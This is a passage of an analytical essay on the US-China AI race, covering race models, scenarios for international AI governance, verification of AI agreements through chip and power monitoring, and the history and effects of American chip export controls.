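In the academic paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that both an AI race and the language of a race were dangerous, since either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or increase the risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the "arms race" narrative misrepresented the risks of AI and added new ones.

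One mechanism in the race models is that talk can change e, the measure of how people feel about a rival's success, even though it can't directly change how many chips a country has. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Somebody who believed that would have an enmity close to 1, or perhaps above it. With a gap of 0.2, raising e from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and increases the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent, even if neither side's technology changes.

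There is good evidence that American companies have used the idea of a race to get what they want from government. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes many cases. According to a New Yorker report it cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a campaign website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead.

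Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with the article's author on the research behind it, now calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". His claim depends partly on what China is doing. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would presumably need. Zhipu AI, one of the better-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

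This is decent evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence of what China wants. A government with a secret programme would be unlikely to mention it in a published plan. Low spending may also reflect a lack of chips and capital rather than a lack of ambition, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The absence of a central stock of computing power is stronger evidence, because such a stock would be hard to hide.

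The standard reply to the objection is that the competition is real whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded part of this in 2018, when they wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. Stafford and colleagues pointed out that by 2022 both governments had policies meant to secure a lead in the most advanced chips. But a contest over chips does not establish that there was a race to AGI. A country that doesn't believe the first to build AGI will rule the world can still want a strong AI industry, just as it might want a strong car industry.

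There is much less evidence that American talk of an AI race has made China race than that it has influenced Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by announcing a race for global dominance. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. But this is one remark, and American chip controls had given Beijing a more concrete reason for suspicion almost three years earlier.

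### The race returns with names

In 2024 two widely read essays again described the AI race as one between countries rather than unnamed teams. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI was a decisive strategic technology, that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI, and that the free world's survival was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of American computing power and energy supply. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a group of allied countries should develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits or face a superior military equipped with AI.

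In the models' terms, Aschenbrenner assumed very high enmity and very high decisiveness. He forecast how China's leaders would behave once they understood the technology, so Chinese policy in 2024 could not refute his claim. The AI+ Initiative and the 2026 five-year plan count somewhat against it, since by March 2026 the Chinese government had seen about two more years of progress and still wasn't treating AI as a race to AGI. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, as soon after publishing the essay he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

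Barnett and Scher based the first scenario below on the two essays and compared it with three others. The ratings are their own judgements of how much of each danger a scenario involves. The last column shows what each scenario would require of China.

| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in | What China would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | Stay behind, without going to war over it |
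| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | See and disrupt American projects, and fear the same |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | Nothing in particular |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Accept limits and let others check them |

"Lock-in" means that a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent. In the US National Project scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. To succeed, the government would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, keep the technology away from terrorists, prevent its own AI from escaping control and prevent its own officials from seizing power. Barnett and Scher think some of these tasks are so difficult that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* is comparable and has two alternative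 endings, "Race" and "Slowdown". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027* speculative science fiction.

The Threat of Sabotage scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the United States came close to building a dominant AI system, China could disable the project, and the United States could do the same to China. In their proposal, neither country tries to build such a system because each knows the other could sabotage it. The paper combines this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen domestic industry.

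The idea depends on China being willing and able to attack American data centres or computer networks, and on each government knowing how far the other has got. The comparison with nuclear weapons supports the logic of deterrence, but gives little evidence on whether those conditions hold for AI. Barnett and Scher point out that security in AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments. Each government can probably see the other's progress well today, because frontier training still takes so many chips. This would become harder if developers found a way to train powerful AI with far fewer.

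Other researchers challenged the case for a national project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes the view, often held by the project's supporters, that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is better off racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They argue that racing increases several dangers, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes the other side more likely to race. If so, racing isn't in a country's own interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI.

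*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would be decisive, and China's leaders know this, an American project gives them a strong reason to race, or to attack before the project is finished. A stronger case for racing therefore also makes the race more dangerous. This reasoning assumes that China's leaders understand what is at stake and respond rationally. It is weaker if they see AI mainly as a tool for economic growth, but then the United States also has less reason to race.

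The worked example from the 2013 model shows how both sides can be partly right. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader gets 0.4 and the laggard gets 0.2. If the laggard withdrew for good, the leader could choose complete safety. The leader would then get 1 and the laggard 0.5, so both would gain from ending the race. But once the leader had chosen complete safety, the laggard could return, overtake it at a safety level just under 0.8, and do even better. The leader knows this, so a promise to stay out won't get it to slow down. Whether racing is self-defeating therefore depends a good deal on whether the laggard can commit to staying out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a new model to explore how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

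Barnett and Scher's favoured scenario is meant to make such commitments possible. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use it for a halt that might last decades. Barnett and Scher expect this to be hard, and they don't claim that China is ready to take part. They list how to get the parties to agree as an open research question. In their Light-Touch scenario, companies carry on much as they do now. They write that they have seen no credible account of how this could last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies.

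## Cooperation between great powers as a research goal

Barnett and Scher left open the question of how to get rival governments to accept limits on AI. Dafoe had spent the last three pages of his chapter on security on the same question in 2018. He considered large institutions, including one that would run advanced AI development for the whole world. Later researchers mostly asked smaller questions, such as which safety research rivals could share and how an inspector could tell what a data centre had been used for.

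### Norms, treaties and four kinds of agency

Dafoe ranked the political options by how explicit they are. A norm is a shared understanding of which visible actions are unacceptable and the consequences for a state that takes them. Norms need no formal agreement, but they tend to be crude. Treaties specify what counts as compliance, which makes them more effective but harder to negotiate. An institution such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) adds permanent staff who settle unclear cases, check compliance and sometimes enforce it. Dafoe thought international cooperation often develops in that order.

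He then described four models of a third-party institution, each stronger than the one before:

1. A safety agency sets and administers standards. Dafoe considered this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because governments can't identify a violation until they agree on what compliance is.
2. An agency like the WTO or the IAEA also checks compliance and rules on violations. It can then authorise states to impose sanctions.
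3. A stronger agency has the means to enforce the rules itself.
4. An "Atomic Development Authority" controls the dangerous materials. For AI, it would hold a monopoly on the most strategic systems and operate largely outside the control of the great powers.

The fourth model comes from 1946, when American officials proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that an international authority should control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. The United States presented a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe largely blamed Stalin for the failure, so he did not consider it a clean test of whether international control can work.

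He also thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology, because countries could manage without nuclear energy, while AI seemed likely to transform every sector of the economy. The officials of 1946 could identify steps in nuclear production that a country needs only if it wants a bomb. AI has no such obvious line, since a system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one.

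### Six conditions for agreement

Dafoe conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate on advanced AI under six conditions:

1. Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement and expect little from acting alone.
2. They trust each other in other matters.
3. They broadly agree on what the agreement should contain, which is easier if it is simple.
4. Anyone can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
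5. A side that keeps its word loses little if the other cheats, for example because cheating takes a long time to pay off.
6. Neither side has much else to gain by cheating.

He expected AI to do poorly on agreement on content, verification, the cost of being cheated and the temptation to cheat. He was more hopeful about shared interest, provided governments came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human existence. He was also hopeful about trust, because China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship compared to other international arms races".

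The two governments have since found a shared interest, mainly in stopping other people from misusing AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to cybersecurity to release publicly. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says that American officials then became more open to regulation, and that Bessent promised a protocol with China to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". But the Trump administration still expects much from acting alone. In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

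Dafoe's premise about trust was doubtful even in 2018, when his agenda mentioned Trump's trade war. During Trump's first term, Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* noted that Americans were comparing the rivalry to the Cold War almost daily. Relations worsened after the chip controls of 2022. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Yet the countries reached both of their agreements on military AI, one about nuclear weapons in 2024 and one about human involvement in 2026, after relations had worsened. Trust may matter less for a narrow promise that requires them to give up little than for a limit on what each country can build.

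These two agreements also fit Dafoe's conjecture that simple agreements are easier to reach, but a simple agreement can hide disagreement. No written statement from the talks mentions the 2026 understanding, and in a single interview Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An armed drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first rule but might not break the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

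Outsiders would struggle to check either promise. Satellite images can show a missile silo, but not whether an officer or a program chose the target. Checking how a country uses large numbers of chips is easier, and most verification research has been about that.

A country now seems to have more to lose if its rival cheats on an AI agreement than it did in 2018. Dafoe thought agreement would be easier if defence had the advantage over attack and if states could predict that near-term AI systems would not be transformative. Mythos is evidence against both conditions, since defenders can't patch every flaw that such a model might find. It is more encouraging that cheating would still take time, because a secret frontier project would need thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers.

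The temptation to cheat on limits, or to refuse them, has probably grown as well. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in both countries appear to have retreated from ambitious rules on large-scale AI because each government fears falling behind. In China, the retreat came amid discussion that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

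### What Americans thought, and what the two cultures misunderstood

Dafoe's condition about shared interest depends on what people believe, and GovAI tried to measure those beliefs in the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, and GovAI published the results in January 2019. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment on how people react to arguments about an arms race.

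Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
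- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

On average, Americans weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's views on one policy predicted almost nothing about their views on the other. Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, and its readers were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The Hawking article also warned of catastrophic war, so the warning alone can't explain the result. The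 speaker or the wording may have made the difference.

GovAI also asked respondents how likely the two countries were to cooperate on particular problems, giving each person three of the five. Average estimates ranged from 40 per cent for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48 per cent for making AI systems act in line with human values. This narrow range suggests that most people had no strong view about where cooperation would work. The survey is also old and covers only Americans, though GovAI planned to put similar questions to Chinese respondents.

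In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and three colleagues published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, which examined mistrust between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. They argued that people often underestimate how much of this mistrust comes from misunderstandings rather than real disagreements about values. They also pointed out that countries can agree on practical matters without sharing abstract principles, and that they don't need to agree about every use of AI. They recommended translating important documents, exchanging researchers and writing research agendas on cross-cultural topics.

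Better translation may help where one side is mistaken about the other's laws or intentions, but it is less useful where their interests conflict. The American officials who restricted chip sales understood that China wanted advanced AI, and a better translation of the Chinese plan would not have changed their minds.

### From ending the race to sharing safety research

Some writers had suggested more selective cooperation from the start. Brookings listed areas where American and Chinese interests might overlap, including medical diagnosis, weather modelling and limits on AI in warfare. By 2025 researchers were also distinguishing between areas of AI safety. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask which kinds of safety research a country could share without helping its rival build more dangerous AI.

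Proponents of cooperation take encouragement from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and American engineers could explain the early designs without revealing secrets about the weapons. AI safety isn't always so easy to separate from capability. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly for safety, but this training also makes the models more useful.

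Bucknall and colleagues therefore assess four risks of joint work: it might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than it helps the country that shares, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do deliberate harm. The table summarises their assessments for four areas of research.

| Area | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
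| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims that a country has already made | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment; a partner may plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols and best practices | They record what everybody already knows | A state may steer a standard to favour its own companies | Easier |
| Shared infrastructure | All partners can use it, so a secret advantage is less likely | Software and computing power have other uses; a partner may insert a backdoor | Harder |
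| Evaluations | Testing a system doesn't directly improve it | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it; tests of hacking ability may reveal secrets | Harder |

Each area has exceptions to these general judgements. For instance, a joint test of whether models produce biased text carries little risk, even though evaluations are generally harder to share. Bucknall and colleagues also recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, so that hidden flaws are more likely to be found.

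They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, which limits what a government can conclude from their judgements. Shared protocols may be safe because they add little to what each side already knows. Low-risk research can also produce methods that are risky to use. Two groups of scientists can design an inspection method together without seeing any secrets, but the inspectors who later apply it will be inside a working data centre, where they might see some.

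American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country American researchers' foreign co-authors most often came from, and it kept that position, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends in 2022, the year the United States introduced its chip controls. It can't show whether worsening relations have since reduced joint work.

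### How to check an agreement

Dafoe treated trust and verification as separate conditions, but better verification can partly make up for a lack of trust, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less need to believe what the rival says. Work on AI verification has grown enough that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls it a recently emerged research agenda with technical and governance sides.

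According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that what a country declares about its AI is true and complies with the rules, and that the country isn't doing anything it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to collect evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If one method fails, inspectors can still rely on the others.

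The power-meter method shows how the two parts fit together. Suppose inspectors want to know what a data centre with 10,000 chips did over 30 days.

1. The operator declares every job it ran. For a training run, it keeps the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals.
2. Inspectors choose a few of these intervals at random. On a separate set of chips that both sides have secured, they start from one saved copy, repeat the declared training and compare the result with the next copy. If the two match, the training probably happened as declared. The secured chips can report the result without showing the model to the inspectors.
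3. Inspectors add up the computing that all the declared jobs needed. Say it comes to 270,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for a day.
4. They use power readings to estimate how much computing the site actually did. If all 10,000 chips were busy throughout, the total is 300,000 chip-days.
5. They ask about the difference. Here it is 30,000 chip-days, enough to keep 1,000 chips busy on a secret project for the whole month.

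In this invented example, a 10 per cent error in the power estimate would be enough to hide the project. Baker and colleagues list the estimate as an unsolved problem, because inspectors would need to know how much power an efficient version of each job should draw. A cheater might also declare wasteful code that appears to need more computing than the real job did. Someone would still have to develop tests for such tricks and design tamper-proof enclosures for the equipment. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but they expect countries could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

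Even a perfect version of this method would establish only what a country ran, and Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to other research.

Simpler methods are available sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, but inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers this a way to enforce American export rules and suggests that governments could later use the same tools to monitor an international agreement.

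All of these methods require inspectors to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that they concentrate on monitoring known data centres and pay less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few factories make them, but finding existing chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI located the facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and legal powers would do better.

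The main difficulty in enforcing an agreement is finding small data centres. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms allow developers to build dangerous AI with fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of enforcement do. They considered only technical feasibility, so political and legal obstacles could make an agreement fail much sooner.

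One response is to limit research that makes AI cheaper to build. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to check compliance with such limits, and acknowledges that work on verification could also show people how to avoid detection.

### Would either side keep its word?

Sceptics of cooperation point to China's record. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that governments should not steal commercial secrets through hacking. A few years later, Brookings, which otherwise favours selective cooperation, cited reports that China had resumed the practice. ChinaFile summarises critics who say that Beijing has a long history of deception in arms control and military communication, and that it will use AI talks mainly to complain about export controls. At the 2024 Geneva talks, Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation.

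Beijing could also see a limit on frontier AI as a trap. It would hold both countries roughly where they are while the United States is ahead, and the American government is openly trying to stay ahead by restricting China's access to chips. In 1963, a year before its first nuclear test, China made a similar objection to the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. It refused to join and denounced the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to protect their monopoly.

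Advocates of cooperation usually answer concerns about distrust by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other and still negotiated nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues argue that extreme shared dangers can bring rivals together quickly, as happened after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The two countries also ran joint tests of ways to verify limits on nuclear explosions. Dafoe cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a success to learn from. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew, so China also has reason to wonder how long an American promise would last.

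The history of the Cold War partly supports the sceptics. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned biological weapons but had no inspection system. It went on to run a huge secret programme, which included the laboratory in Sverdlovsk that leaked anthrax in 1979. Missile treaties held up better, partly because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. AI resembles both cases, because a large data centre is about as easy to find as a silo, but the work inside it is as hard to observe from outside as a laboratory's.

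## The American lead and chip export controls

The large data centres that could make an AI agreement verifiable depend on chips from very few suppliers. A government that doubts it can get such an agreement could therefore try to cut off its rival's supply of chips instead. Unlike the researchers who had modelled AI races, those who studied this option asked how large the American lead was and whether control over chips could preserve it.

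### From software to chip factories

Dafoe had asked only in passing how a state might restrict access to compute. Carrick Flynn, who had worked with him at Oxford, gave a more specific answer in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a brief for CSET. Flynn advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software, because researchers publish much of it and anyone can copy it. He thought the machines that make advanced chips were a better target, since few companies can build them.

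Saif Khan and Flynn worked out the idea in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020). Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold nearly all the equipment that advanced chip factories need. If those countries withheld it together, China would have to keep importing its best chips. Exporters could then sell chips for ordinary uses but refuse buyers such as military or surveillance agencies. The plan works only while China is still buying, so it differs from refusing advanced chips to the whole country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now also argues for keeping China dependent, but uses the argument to oppose tight controls on the chips themselves.

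The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended in its final report of March 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped that kind of target, saying that a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike the commission's target, Sullivan's had no threshold at which officials could say the United States had met it.

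*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gave general reasons for governing AI through chips: they come from few suppliers, they are easy to count, and large clusters of them are easy to detect. These properties are as useful for inspecting data centres under a treaty as for enforcing an export ban. Sastry and colleagues also warned that governments could abuse such powers, and recommended limiting them to very large amounts of compute.

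### The rule of October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They worked in four steps:

1. BIS defined an advanced chip by two numbers. The first was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. A chip that reached both 4,800 on the first measure and 600 gigabytes per second on the second needed a licence for sale to China, and BIS would normally refuse one.
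2. BIS applied this to chips made abroad. Advanced chip factories rely on American software and equipment, so BIS claimed authority over the chips that TSMC makes with them in Taiwan.
3. It restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory.
4. It barred American citizens, residents and companies from helping those factories without a licence.

Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, crossed both thresholds. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 (624 × 8), and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced the exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing speed the same, and sold the result to China as the A800. It later did much the same with the more powerful H100, which became the H800. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview in ChinaTalk,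 a newsletter on China and technology, Heim said that the oversight that allowed these sales had set the United States back a year.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of how fast chips exchange data and relying on processing power, with a second test for small chips that have high processing power for their area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400 on the processing power measure but has fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them. Japan and the Netherlands had meanwhile introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

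| Date | Change in American policy | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds | Nvidia sells China the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more equipment | Memory becomes a bottleneck for Chinese chipmakers |
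| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule: licensing of chips worldwide, and of some model weights | The Trump administration announces in May that it won't enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Nvidia's sales of it to China stop |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages companies from buying |
| December 2025 | Trump announces sales of the H200 in return for 25% | BIS begins case-by-case review in January 2026; China in effect blocks most imports |
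| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips through foreign data centres | Existing providers have until February 2027 to get permission |

The reversals of 2025 are hard to fit into one strategy. In April the administration treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell freely to China, but in December it agreed to sell the H200, which is almost six times as powerful according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. That sale might make sense if the government wants revenue or wants China to stay dependent on American technology, but not if it wants the largest possible lead.

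### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent computing time on them. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether renting out their computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power was outside its rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

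The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting in most countries. Nobody needs a licence to rent out a few chips. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure from the 2023 rule. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The process has several parts:

1. A supplier has to find out who will use the data centre. If the operator won't answer, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.
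2. If the supplier knows that the centre gives companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China more than the threshold amount, it needs a licence. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several linked sites.
3. The duty continues after the sale. An operator whose chips once served other customers needs permission before it starts providing that much compute to Chinese ones.
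4. Operators that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers. It formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights that Barnett and Scher had asked about (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

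Enforcement is uncertain for political and legal reasons. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS must apply it. BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals, which surprised many companies. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly gives BIS power over computing services. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, so an inspector would have to tell chips that rank short videos from chips that train a model. The exemption could matter a great deal, because ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that one customer, probably ByteDance, provides 69 per cent of revenue at the company with the two largest rental sites in Johor, Malaysia.

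### The argument from the lead

Someone can support chip controls for military reasons without caring about AI safety. The argument that they make AI safer has four premises:

1. A larger American lead makes the race safer.
2. Compute largely determines the lead.
3. Denying chips to China enlarges the lead at a tolerable cost in hostility.
4. The leader spends its lead on safety.

Dario Amodei gave the argument its best-known recent form in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which proposed slowing frontier development. He wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slowed by more than that, he argued, projects associated with the Party would pull ahead. Export controls would therefore make room for a slowdown by protecting that lead. Three years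 into the controls, Chhabra (2025) had told the Senate, on behalf of Amodei's company, Anthropic, that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips, so both companies have commercial reasons for their positions.

The race models support the first premise only under certain conditions. In the simplest model, the leader's safety level is s = d/e, where d is the gap in capability and e is enmity. Suppose controls raise d from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity stays at 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the controls also raise enmity to 1, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster increases from 60 to 70 per cent. With d at 0.3, the leader is safer than before only if enmity stays below 0.75. In this model, controls improve safety only when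 they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

The condition is harder to meet because a rival can become more hostile on the day of an announcement, while a chip shortage takes years to build up. If enmity doubled at once and the gap had not yet changed, safety would fall to 0.2 before recovering to 0.3. Widening the gap slightly does not always help either, since Stafford and colleagues found that a moderate lead over a capable and very hostile rival can be worse than no lead.

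### How large the lead is

Epoch AI measures the American lead with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each new Chinese model, Epoch finds when an American model first scored as high. On this measure Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days earlier, scored 144.6, each with a margin of several points. The margins don't overlap, so the American lead that month was probably real, but the scores are too uncertain to give it as a precise number of months.

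Epoch AI measures the American lead by public release dates. American companies often keep their best models for internal use for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might grow to nine months.

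The American lead looks negligible on other measures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7 per cent, and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, called such differences close to the margin of error. The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores as 1,503 and 1,464 in March 2026. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. This small advantage in pleasing users is weak evidence about ability in hacking or AI research, where the risks that motivate a slowdown are greatest. A joint American and British assessment found the Chinese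 model Kimi K3 well behind in hacking skills.

### How much of it is compute

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the Institute estimated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that. The Institute attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

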